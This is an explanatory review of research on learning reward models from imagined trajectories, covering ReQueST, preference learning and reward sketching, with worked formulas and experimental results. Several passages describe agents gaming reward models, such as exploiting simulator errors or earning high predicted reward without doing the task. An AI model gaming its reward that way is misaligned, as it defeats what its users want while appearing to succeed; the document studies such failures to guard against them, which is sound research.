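# Learning reward models from hypothetical behaviour: can labels on events that never happen be trusted?

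## What it means to learn a reward from behaviour that never happens

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and adjusts to collect more reward. Outside games, this is difficult for two reasons. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and for a task like driving nobody can write a rule that covers everything a passenger cares about. The agent also has to cause bad outcomes to learn about them. As Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, an agent that learns only from its own experience has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. In their simulated arena with an open edge, a standard agent fell off more than 900 times, even in its best case, before it learned to stay on.

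Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. Leike and Reddy (2019) address what they regard as its hardest version in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind. The agent starts out not knowing how its surroundings work or where the dangers lie, and it can learn about danger only from a human user. Leike and Reddy propose showing the user behaviour that has never happened. A simulator learned from data produces a short video of the car going over the edge, the user labels it unsafe, and the agent learns from the label.

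The proposal depends on the labels being right. A video of an event that never happened may misrepresent what would have happened, and the person labelling it may have no good way to judge it.

### The terms, on one mountain road

Suppose a self-driving car is learning to deliver parcels along a mountain road with a drop on one side. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the car's position, heading and speed, or simply what its camera sees), a set of actions (steering, accelerator, brake), a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here the transition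 rule is unknown and the reward function exists only in the user's judgement. The user can tell good driving from bad, but the agent cannot observe the reward directly.

A trajectory is the record of a drive, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The true worth of a trajectory is the sum of r over its steps. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and the goal is to find a policy whose trajectories have the highest expected worth.

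Since the agent cannot observe r, it needs a reward model, written r̂, which is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts how good the user would judge a state or a step to be. The model learns from labels, which are the user's answers to queries. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper behind the DeepMind post, uses the labels good, neutral and unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues have people use the mouse to draw a curve of the reward at each moment of a video. Other methods have the user choose the better of two segments.

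A world model, also called a dynamics model, is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Chaining these predictions produces an imagined trajectory. A hypothetical query is a request for the user to label an imagined trajectory or a pair of them. In a driving task, for example, the world model predicts where the car ends up if the wheel turns left, and the reward model predicts whether the user would mind.

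An agent can drive with these two models alone, by model-predictive control. The agent of Rahtz and colleagues simulates 128 random action sequences in the world model, each 100 steps long (a second or two of movement), and adds up the predicted rewards along each. It carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest total in the real environment, then plans again from its new state. The car can thus reject a plan that ends in the ravine without trying it, provided that the world model predicts the fall and the reward model scores it as bad.

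If either model is wrong, the planner tends to exploit the error, because it searches for high scores and errors can produce them. Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a high score from the reward model but does poorly at what the user wants. Suppose every clip labelled "good" showed clear tarmac ahead of the car. A car parked facing an empty lay-by would then earn a high predicted reward at every step, even though it delivers no parcels.

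A common guard is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same labels and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If four reward models give four different scores to a car on wet gravel, a label for that situation is probably worth having. But low disagreement doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, because networks trained on the same mistaken label can all give the same wrong score.

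### The loop that shows people real clips

Hypothetical queries depart from the pattern set by *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in the environment and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from what the agent has just done and sends them to a person, who says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. In the third, the system refits the reward model to all the answers so far. The agent then trains against the updated model, and the system sends out new clips.

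To get from "this clip is better" to a number per step, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Write R̂(A) for the sum of predicted rewards over segment A. The predicted probability that the user prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If A totals 3 and B totals 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance of winning; if they tie, it gives 50%. Chess ratings work the same way, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' scores. Training adjusts r̂ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices.

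The formula assumes that people err mostly on close calls and almost never on clear ones. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their own labellers, so they added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted certainty at 95% however large the gap. The cap limits the damage from a careless answer. With a gap of 10 points, the penalty for one contrary answer is about 10 without the cap and about 3 with it. They also dropped every pair that a labeller called incomparable. Both measures suit occasional slips on ordinary clips, but if a labeller consistently misjudges one kind of clip, the formula treats those answers as information about what the labeller wants.

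With 700 human comparisons, agents trained this way nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed but often good. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still describes this type of reward model as the standard one for learning from preferences.

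The loop is economical when interaction with the environment is far cheaper than a person's time, as the 2017 paper remarks it often is. That is true of Atari, but on the mountain road a single interaction may wreck a car or do worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, make the same complaint about the loop's current form, online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They point out that every round requires retraining a policy and running it, and that a useful set of comparisons has to include plenty of bad behaviour, which a person or machine must first carry out.

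Replacing real clips with imagined ones changes where the bad behaviour comes from but little else in the method. The Bradley–Terry formula works on an imagined pair exactly as it does on a real one. Leike and Reddy split the work into two phases. The user first labels hypothetical behaviour until the reward model predicts rewards and unsafe states well enough, and an agent starts acting only after that.

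Besides being safer, learning from hypothetical behaviour can provide information that real behaviour doesn't. If the drop is always on the left of the training road, the labels on real clips fit a reward for keeping right as well as they fit a reward for avoiding drops. More driving on that road won't distinguish the two rewards, but a label on one imagined clip with the drop on the right will. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Two value systems can agree in all common situations and differ only in a rare one like this, so a label is most useful there. But the world model also has the least data on rare situations, and the user has the least practice with them.

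### Three things that "without interaction" can mean

Papers in this area often claim to learn a reward without interacting with the environment. This claim has at least three different meanings, and the differences matter to anyone who cares about the car.

In Reddy and colleagues' version, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), the agent does not act while the reward model is learning, but the world model comes from real data gathered beforehand. I call this the frozen world model. Rahtz and colleagues use the same approach, and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) continues this line of work.

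With a frozen world model, the danger may only have moved to an earlier stage. Reddy and colleagues gathered their data with random policies, and they concede that such exploration may visit unsafe states. On the mountain road, random steering soon sends the car into the ravine. The paper argues that one world model can serve any number of later tasks, which spreads the risk, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace the random driving. Rahtz and colleagues took the second approach, paying twenty contractors for 160 hours in total to explore the arena while avoiding its dangers. The contractors' mistakes caused every safety violation in training. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure without any trajectory that contained an unsafe state, the finished agent was not significantly less safe. The accidents were therefore not needed as data, which is encouraging. But the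 method still needs people who can explore widely without coming to harm, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that this is possible in something like helicopter aerobatics.

The earlier stage is also easy to omit when counting training data. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with PEBBLE, which learns from real clips. In a simple maze both reach a 100% success rate, the paper's method after 30 trajectories and PEBBLE after 200. But the paper's world model had already been trained on 1,000 trajectories, while PEBBLE's own preliminary phase used 150, so the totals are 1,030 and 350. In a harder version of the maze, where the agent sees only images, the paper's method reached 25% success after 2,800 trajectories, or 69% with the help of ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded after 8,300.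 Whether a learned simulator reduces real-world exposure therefore depends on the task and on how often the simulator is reused. The paper's method is also a hybrid, because the user compares imagined plans but the agent carries out the first action of each plan in the real environment throughout reward learning.

In a second meaning, the agent practises in a refreshed world model, one kept up to date with data from its own actions. The best-known family of such algorithms is Dreamer. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) describes its training as alternating between fitting the world model to past experience, improving the policy on imagined sequences, and collecting new data in the environment. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy can improve without querying the real environment for every update. The agent therefore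 needs fewer real drives, but it still makes some while it is learning. Dreamer also ordinarily learns from rewards that the environment supplies, without input from a user. Reddy and colleagues suggest refreshing the world model as future work, because a good one is hard to learn from a fixed dataset in visually complex environments. This would make the simulator more accurate, but the car would have to drive on the real cliff road while only half-trained.

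An algorithm can collect labels on imagined behaviour even while the agent is acting. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person supervises an agent as it acts and takes over when it goes wrong. The algorithm turns each takeover into preference labels on forecast states that the agent had not yet reached, so the labels concern events that the person prevented.

In the strictest sense, learning from behaviour that never happens uses no environment data at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a language model propose measurable features of the task and a plausible range for each, then build imagined trajectories by drawing values from those ranges. In the mountain road example, a query might compare a fast delivery with two near misses to a slow one with none. This method needs no earlier data collection, which could itself be dangerous. But it also has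 no learned simulator to check whether any car could produce those figures, and the agent that will use the finished reward function still needs somewhere to learn to drive.

### Three gaps between what was learned and what is asked

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model or person learned from and the cases they now face. Discussions of hypothetical queries tend to use the term for three separate gaps, with different causes and fixes.

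One gap lies between the world model's training data and the queries. The contractors who drove the mountain road kept to the tarmac, so the world model has never received a frame of a car leaving it. If asked for a film of the car crossing the verge, the network will still produce one, and it may show the car rolling along on a surface that does not exist. The user reasonably labels this as fine, which is correct for the film but wrong for the real road. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a system that searches for trajectories with unusual scores tends to drift towards places where the simulator's errors produce them. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) tries to repair a world model in those regions. The gap leads to false pictures, in which the simulator leaves out real hazards or adds ones that do not exist. With no environment data, the same gap appears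 as combinations of feature values that no real trajectory could have.

Even with a perfect simulator, the labeller may lack the experience to judge a query. Suppose the world model correctly predicts a slow slide on black ice, and shows it to someone who has never driven in winter. The slide looks gentle to them, so their label may be noise, a guess or a confident mistake, and need not express what the user wants. Real clips can also confuse people. Christiano and colleagues found that with short clips their raters needed a while to understand the situation, and they suspect that confusing clips explain why their agent never beat the first level of the game Qbert on human labels. Reddy and colleagues warn that queries optimised with no pressure towards realism can be incomprehensible to the user, though their own experiments used simulated users, which have no trouble understanding queries.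 Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least the approach to one. They think this is reasonable for present tasks but possibly too strong for future systems that find ways to misbehave which people cannot detect.

The last gap is between the queries and deployment. Suppose the films were accurate and the user judged them well, but they showed a dry road in daylight and the car is now driving in snow. The reward model has to extrapolate, which can lead to missed dangers and reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem even with clips of the agent's actual behaviour. When they collected labels only at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the labels did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. Their remedy was to keep collecting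 labels as the agent's behaviour changed, an option that a method without interaction gives up.

This is also the gap that hypothetical queries are best suited to close, since a world model can generate snow, or a drop on the right, before the car encounters either. In two of their three tests, Reddy and colleagues had the agent face conditions at deployment that were rare or absent in training, and the imagined queries did much better than real clips. When they evaluated the same two tasks under training conditions, the imagined queries did no better than real clips, or did worse, so the advantage comes from covering unfamiliar conditions.

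More unusual queries cover more of the situations the car might one day meet, but they are harder to simulate accurately and harder for the user to judge. The training set stores only the state and the label, so it doesn't show whether the simulated video was accurate or the user was guessing.

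## How ReQueST builds imagined behaviour, and how it was tested

Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST, which searches for the imagined clip whose label would be most useful for training the reward model. The search deducts points for whatever is improbable under the world model, and a single setting controls the size of the deduction and so how strange the queries can be. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. Its final abstract describes the queries as "what if?" questions. For example, a query might show a car's imagined behaviour and ask whether the person would mind it.

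The researchers first fit a world model to recorded data. They then repeat a cycle in which the program generates imagined clips, the user labels them, and the program refits the reward model to all the labels so far.

### The generative model and the classifier

ReQueST needs a generative model of trajectories, one that can produce trajectories and can also assign a probability to any trajectory at all. It has two parts: a distribution p(s₀) over starting situations, and the world model's distribution p(s′ | s, a) over what follows each action. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product

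p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term for the start and one for each step.

This product has no term for the choice of action, so a trajectory in which a car steers into the ravine and falls can have a high probability. If the car floats instead, the probability is low, provided the world model has learned that cars fall. The penalty for improbability therefore rules out starting situations unlike the recorded ones and consequences that don't follow from the actions, but it still allows disasters, as the method's purpose requires.

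The racing version of ReQueST works with compressed camera images, because searching directly over pixels would be impractical. A network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the frame from that list. A second network, an LSTM (a type with a running memory), predicts the next list from the current one and the action. ReQueST searches only over these lists, and the user sees only the reconstructed frames. But the VAE can turn any list into a picture, including lists that no real frame would produce.

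The reward model is a classifier. For each step of a clip, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, it predicts the probabilities that the step is "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". Each category has a fixed reward. If these rewards were +1, 0 and −1, a step rated 20% good, 70% neutral and 10% unsafe would have a predicted reward of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. ReQueST trains several such networks, training each to maximise the probability of the user's recorded labels, and averages their predicted probabilities.

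Labelling every step yields a lot of data. A preference between two 50-step clips gives one answer about 100 steps and leaves open which moment decided it, while step labels would identify that moment directly. Labelling each step also takes the user more effort. Liu and colleagues object to ReQueST for this reason, and in their own method the user only chooses which of two whole trajectories they prefer. The 2020 tests did not reveal this extra effort because a program did the labelling.

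### Four scores for a query

Ideally, the program would choose the clip whose label would most improve the agent's eventual behaviour. To find it, the program would have to consider every possible label for every possible clip, retrain the reward model on each, plan with the result and compare the plans, which would take far too much computation. Reddy and colleagues instead use four scores that are easier to compute, which they call proxies for the value of information. Each score is an acquisition function, written J(τ), and is used to produce its own set of clips.

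**Uncertainty.** This score measures how far the networks in the ensemble disagree. Write pᵢ for the category probabilities from network i, and p̄ for the average over all m networks. For one step, the score is

U = (1/m) × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. A clip's score combines the scores of its steps.

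A small case can be worked by hand. Take two networks and, for simplicity, two categories, safe and unsafe. Shown a car on wet gravel, network A gives (0.9, 0.1) and network B gives (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5). For network A,

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

Network B gives the same value by symmetry, so U is about 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.) If both networks instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but neither network differs from it, so U is 0.

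The average prediction is a 50% chance of danger in both cases, so a score based on the average alone couldn't distinguish them. The score instead measures how much A and B disagree, because a label is much more informative when they do. If they contradict each other, the user's answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If both predict even odds, they may have learned that the user calls such gravel unsafe about half the time, and one more label will hardly change their predictions.

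The same score also equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In the gravel example that is 0.693 − 0.325, again about 0.37. Liu and colleagues use a formula of the same form to choose the most informative queries, but apply it to the outcome of a comparison instead of the category of a step.

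However, the networks can agree about situations that are missing from their training data. Two networks trained without any examples of snow may both extrapolate from dry tarmac and give (0.9, 0.1). U is then 0, so this score leads to no query about snow. The other three scores don't depend on disagreement between the networks.

**Highest predicted reward.** Here J(τ) is the sum of predicted rewards over the clip, so the program looks for the behaviour that the current reward model rates highest. Leike and Reddy intend this score to expose reward hacking. A search for high reward will find the car parked in front of the empty lay-by, the user will label its steps neutral, and the refitted model will no longer favour parking. After deployment, the agent's planner runs the same sort of search over the same reward model, so these clips in effect preview what the agent would do if it were deployed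 now.

To find behaviour with the **lowest predicted reward**, ReQueST reverses the sign of the sum in J(τ). The resulting clips add potentially unsafe behaviour to the training data, so the reward model can learn to recognise it. They can also expose behaviour that the model wrongly scores as bad. For example, if the model mistakenly gives tunnels a low reward, an agent learning from its own experience will avoid them, and nobody will label a clip of one. A search for low predicted reward will produce such a clip straight away.

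**Novelty.** This score favours clips that lie far from everything the user has labelled, whatever reward they would earn:

J(τ) = −(1/|D|) × Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′)),

where the sum runs over the clips τ′ in the labelled set D, |D| is their number, and d is a distance between clips. An exact copy of a labelled clip contributes exp(0) = 1, and a distant clip contributes almost nothing. With two labelled clips at distances 0.1 and 3, the score is −(0.905 + 0.050)/2 ≈ −0.48. Moving the candidate so that the distances become 2 and 3 raises it to about −0.09. Zero is the ceiling, so once a clip is well clear of the labelled ones, going further brings next to no gain.

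Liu and colleagues' second contrast with their own method understates what ReQueST does. They write that ReQueST plans with the learned rewards only when learning is over, while their method uses the reward learned so far to produce queries that improve as it goes. But two of ReQueST's four scores optimise the current reward model, so the clips they produce change after every round of labels. The real difference is that Liu and colleagues' agent acts in the environment between rounds, unlike ReQueST's.

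### Weighing realism against information

To make a query, the program solves

maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

over trajectories τ, once for each acquisition function. The constant λ (lambda) is the setting mentioned at the start. It works as an exchange rate between information and realism.

Two invented clips show the effect of λ. In one, the car balances upright on the crash barrier. The networks' predictions differ widely, so J = 0.60, but nothing like it is in the data, so log p = −40. In the other, the car has two wheels on the verge, with J = 0.30 and log p = −5. At λ = 0.001, the totals J + λ log p are 0.56 and 0.295, so the program chooses the balancing car. At λ = 0.01, they are 0.20 and 0.25, so it chooses the car on the verge. The choice changes at a λ just below 0.009. At λ = 0, realism has no effect, and as λ grows without limit, only trajectories that are feasible under the world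 model remain.

The search uses gradient-based trajectory optimisation. The reward model and the world model are both neural networks, so the program can calculate, for each number in the clip, whether raising it slightly would raise the total. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the directions that raise the total, and repeats. In ordinary active learning, a program picks the most useful example from an existing pool, whereas ReQueST creates its own examples and so isn't limited to what anyone has recorded.

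Later methods have mostly kept imagined behaviour feasible. Rahtz and colleagues trace the gradient back through both networks to the actions and adjust only the actions, so every frame follows from the world model. They also kept only the searches for highest and lowest reward. Liu and colleagues take their queries from the trajectories their planner generates while searching for a plan. The planner samples many action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples again around them, and repeats. The method saves trajectories from every round, because those from the last round look so alike that a person comparing them would give unreliable answers. It then picks the pairs with the highest information gain. These queries take almost no extra computation to make, but they can cover only behaviour that the planner sampled.

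After the user labels the new clips, ReQueST adds them to the training set, refits the ensemble and searches again. The updated scores lead the search to different clips. Once the user has labelled the parked car neutral, for example, parking no longer has the highest predicted reward, and the search finds whatever the model now overrates. In Leike and Reddy's method, the user ends the loop when satisfied with the reward model, judging largely from the clips. It is a good sign if the search for high reward keeps returning sensible driving, but this isn't evidence about behaviour the search hasn't reached.

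The agent then drives by model-predictive control. A trial-and-error learner with the same finished reward model would still have to go over the edge to learn which actions lead there.

### Three tests with a program as the user

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks without human labellers. Instead, a program that knew the true reward answered every query. This is a sensible way to start because it allows many runs and gives an exact standard to measure against, but it also means that none of the labels were guesses.

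The researchers compared ReQueST with two methods adapted from earlier work, both of which use labels on real behaviour in the training environment. One uses random trajectories. The other uses trajectories from an agent that tries to maximise the current reward model, much as in the loop Christiano and colleagues built in 2017.

**Handwritten digits.** MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten numerals. Here each query is a single synthetic image, and the reward model only has to learn which label the user would give it. Reddy and colleagues made sure that no digit appeared in both the training and test environments, so a method that labels only what it encounters in training never gets a label for a test digit. ReQueST can generate images of test digits and ask the user about them, and it did much better on the test than methods that can't.

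It could draw them because its image generator had learned from all the digits, including those in the test environment. ReQueST therefore had information that the methods it was compared with lacked, though this information included no labels. The setup arguably reflects a common situation, in which unlabelled images of everything are plentiful and labels are scarce. But the test doesn't show that a generator can generate a kind of thing missing from its training data. That ability would matter for a car whose world model was trained without any images of snow.

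In the navigation task, the agent is a point that moves around a square containing a goal region and a trap region. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. According to Leike and Reddy, the methods that learned from real behaviour failed because the agents found the goal at once, had no reason to keep exploring, and never came near the trap. The resulting reward models rated the trap as harmless and also got the extent of the goal wrong.

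ReQueST's reward model detected the trap accurately enough for the finished agent to avoid it completely, while agents trained with the other methods kept crashing. In the charts that Leike and Reddy published, ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 0.9 to near zero as labels accumulated, while the other methods' rates stayed between roughly 0.7 and 0.9. ReQueST's success rate moved between about 0.6 and 0.8, while the other methods' stayed at zero. ReQueST's agent learned to avoid the trap better than it learned to reach the goal. Because it hardly ever crashed but had a success rate below 0.8, a fair share of its test runs must have ended neither in the trap nor at the goal.

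It is less clear how much this result shows about imagined *behaviour*. Each query in this task was a single state, which the program could place anywhere in the square. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the rules of movement by hand, so the task didn't test whether a learned simulator could correctly predict a path into the trap. The experiment does show that a reward model can learn the boundaries of a dangerous region that no agent has visited, if the queries depict that region correctly.

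**Car Racing.** The third task is a video game seen from above, in which a car should cover as many new patches of road as possible and keep off the grass. It is the only one of the three that tests the whole method, because its queries unfold over time under learned dynamics, with the LSTM predicting the frames and the VAE drawing them. ReQueST's agent reached a peak score near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

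Leike and Reddy also published clips that ReQueST made with a fully trained reward model, one for each score. In the clip with the highest predicted reward, the car follows the road round a bend, and in the one with the lowest, it heads for the grass as fast as it can. Both suggest that the reward model had learned the right thing. In the clip with the highest uncertainty, the car creeps up to the edge of the road and slows down. This makes sense, because networks that make similar predictions for tarmac and for grass should differ most at the boundary between them. In the novelty clip, the car stands still, presumably because few of the labelled clips showed a car doing that.

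Grass in a racing game is a mild danger, and the game's physics is easy to learn. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that they had shown the method to work only in simulated domains with fairly simple dynamics, and they name 3D worlds with other agents as the next step. Rahtz and colleagues later took part of that step, using human labellers.

### What happened when the settings changed

Reddy and colleagues also trained with different subsets of the four acquisition functions to find out which mattered. The usefulness of each function depended on the task and on how much labelled data had already accumulated. The amount of data matters because the reward model has learned nothing at the outset, so the clip it scores highest is close to arbitrary, and showing that clip to the user is little better than showing a random one. Later, the highest-scoring clip points to a specific error in the model.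 There is no obvious way to know in advance which functions to drop for a new task, which is perhaps a reason to keep all four.

The results for λ varied even more. Reddy and colleagues swept it from one extreme to the other and found three different optima.

| Task | Setting that worked best |
|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Little or no pressure towards realism; unrealistic queries were essential |
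| MNIST | An intermediate λ |
| Car Racing | Feasible queries only |

In the navigation task, a query is a single state with no movement, so it can be realistic only if it resembles the recorded states. But the program has to learn about the trap, which matters because training never leads there. The more realistic the queries are required to be, the less the program learns about the trap.

The MNIST result is expected from the objective, though this explanation is an inference. With a very high λ, the program keeps producing typical digits that the networks already classify with confidence. With a very low λ, it produces images that resemble no digit, and labels on those do little to help the networks classify real handwriting. The useful queries are untidy but recognisable digits, which an intermediate λ produces.

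In Car Racing, the clips were incomprehensible when the program optimised them freely. This seems to be because the game's frames are represented by compressed descriptions, and most lists of numbers don't correspond to any possible frame. A search that can use any list will therefore mostly produce clips that don't show the game. In the navigation task, every pair of coordinates is a real place in the square, so even an unlikely query is meaningful.

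The project page of Reddy, Dragan and colleagues shows a milder version, with clips tuned to be informative but not completely unconstrained. Three of the four resemble their realistic counterparts but go further towards their aim. The novelty clip shows a different kind of behaviour. Instead of standing still, the car heads for the edge of the map, where the road and grass give way to a white void. A program can still label a car there by applying its rule, but it is much less clear how a person should label it, since the purpose of the game has no bearing on the question.

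The optimum for Car Racing is more informative because the user was simulated, so human confusion can't explain why feasible clips taught the reward model more than unrealistic ones. One likely reason is that each label used on a state the agent will never meet leaves one fewer for the states it will. Human labellers would also be confused by unrealistic clips, so the experiment probably understates how much such clips hurt learning in a visual task.

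Choosing λ is also difficult for anyone who wants to use the method. The best value ranged from one end of the scale to the other across three tasks, and Reddy and colleagues found it by training an agent at each setting and comparing the results. In a video game, this takes only computing time. On a mountain road, each comparison would mean sending out a car with a reward model that might be bad, which is what ReQueST is meant to avoid. A user could tune λ in a separate simulator, but the best value varied so much between tasks that there is little reason to think it would carry over. Otherwise, the user has to choose λ by looking at the clips, which can reveal incomprehensible queries but not uninformative ones.

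### Where the advantage comes from

Wasted labels would also explain why imagined queries lost their advantage in the digit and navigation tasks when the test conditions matched those in training. In that case, real trajectories already sample the right situations in roughly the right proportions, and each label used on an unusual situation leaves one fewer for the situations in the test.

The racing result fits less well. Reddy and colleagues built no comparable difference into that task, and ReQueST still won by a wide margin. This result, from a single game, suggests that choosing clips well can help even when conditions stay the same, perhaps because a half-trained driver produces such monotonous footage.

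An outside test suggests the opposite. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) built their own version of ReQueST as a baseline for a rival method, GEM. In their tasks, an agent watches one demonstration of someone arranging shapes on a flat surface, then has to reach the same goal from a different layout. The demonstration always fits several goals. If the triangle ends up between the circle and the square, the goal may have been to put it near the circle, to the left of the square, or both. The agent can show further arrangements to an oracle, which labels each one acceptable or not.

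In all eight tasks with a simulated oracle, ReQueST failed to learn a reward that worked in the new layout. The setting seemed to suit ReQueST, because conditions changed between training and test and a well-chosen query could resolve the ambiguity. GEM succeeded, but a version of it that asked random questions failed in all eight tasks. GEM also did much better than ReQueST on a ninth task with three human participants.

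Two features of GEM help explain the gap. First, it forms an explicit hypothesis, such as that the square doesn't matter, and searches for an arrangement that the reward under this hypothesis rates highly and the previous reward rates poorly. Each question therefore tests two specific accounts of what the user wants against each other. ReQueST's uncertainty score also favours disagreement, but only among networks that differ through chance differences in training, and these may all contain the same error about what the demonstration shows. Second, GEM applies each answer to more arrangements. If the hypothesis is that only the distance between two shapes matters, GEM can rotate the pair in any way and apply the same reward to every version, while a label in ReQueST applies only to the states in the clip.

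The comparison isn't neutral, because Netanyahu and colleagues were testing their own method and supplied the possible symmetries that GEM chooses from, which are knowledge about arranging objects. But they gave ReQueST the same form of reward function and the same start from the demonstration. The symmetries also don't account for the whole difference, since versions of GEM that lacked a component, including one without the symmetries, managed some of the tasks. A few well-placed dots could outline the trap in the navigation task, but the goals in Netanyahu and colleagues' tasks are relations among several objects, so there are far more arrangements to ask about. Using its scores, ReQueST didn't find the arrangements that mattered within the number of queries allowed.

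## What happens when real people label imagined behaviour

Rahtz and colleagues used paid contractors to label clips instead of a program that follows a fixed rule. People can get bored, and blurred pictures can confuse them. The researchers also moved ReQueST from simple 2D tasks to a first-person 3D world, where a learned simulator has a much harder time producing images that a person can judge.

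The agent sees a 96-by-72-pixel colour image and can move forwards or backwards and turn. The arena holds three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by walking up to it, and an episode lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. In one version of the task the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, and in the other it must avoid touching two red blocks. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smallest arena is the hardest because its hazards are closest to the apples.

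Contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, producing 15,000 recordings, or about 10 million frames. They were instructed to look at everything from many angles and not to eat apples every time, because a world model trained only on efficient apple-eating would learn little about the rest of the arena.

### Drawing a reward with the mouse

Rahtz and colleagues use the term "reward sketches" for the reward curves their contractors drew. Each sketch covers an imagined clip of 50 steps, less than a second of play. The video runs forwards and backwards as the cursor moves, so the contractor can check any frame while drawing. The finished sketch gives each frame a number between −1 and 1. The reward model is a network that learns to predict this number from a single frame.

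The contractors drew the curves according to rules that set the heights on a scale from −10 to 10. The height was 0 for no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 10 only for one very close. If the agent came too near the edge or a block, the curve had to drop straight to −10, even with an apple within reach. The experiment therefore tested whether people can apply a given rule to imagined pictures. It shows that the pictures were mostly legible, but not how well people express their own wishes about strange events.

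The rules also told the contractor to draw 0 if a clip was too blurred to tell what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. But looking at a wall also scored 0, so the training set didn't distinguish clips the contractor couldn't make out from clips where nothing much happened. If the blur hid the edge, the reward model learned that this view of the edge was harmless.

The labelling took two rounds. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips of random movement. Then the program searched for 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, and one contractor spent two hours labelling those. The ten hours of labelling were far fewer than the 160 hours of exploration, but still more than the task needed, because the agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. The whole reward model depended on sketches drawn by one or two people.

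To find mistakes in the sketches, Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on all of them and sorted them by how badly the model fitted them. The worst fits tended to contain real mistakes. They corrected these, retrained and sorted again until they found no more. This procedure suits a task with written rules, where anyone can check a sketch against the rule. If the labels were a user's own judgements, sorting would not show whether a badly fitting sketch was a slip or the one correct label on an unusual clip.

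They also repeated the experiment with the labels from the original ReQueST: good for eating an apple, unsafe near a hazard, and neutral otherwise. The resulting agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating anything, so the reward model had few examples of the behaviour it was meant to reward. With sketches, labellers can also give credit for getting closer to an apple, which far more clips show.

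### Fewer falls, and an agent that fooled a line of code

In the cliff arena, human feedback produced a safer but less capable agent than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The whole procedure caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls, but the finished agent ate only two of the three apples on average. The ordinary learner, which received the true reward for every apple, ate all three once it had stopped falling. An agent moving at random ate one apple and fell off in about half its episodes.

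The agent was not significantly less safe when its simulator was trained without examples of falls, and the labelling rule helps to explain why. Contractors often walked near the edge without falling, so the simulator could still generate the view from there. The rule gave that view the lowest score, so the reward model did not need images of a fall.

This works only if people can see a danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest that a simulator trained on dropped plastic cups might also work for porcelain ones, but they did not test this.

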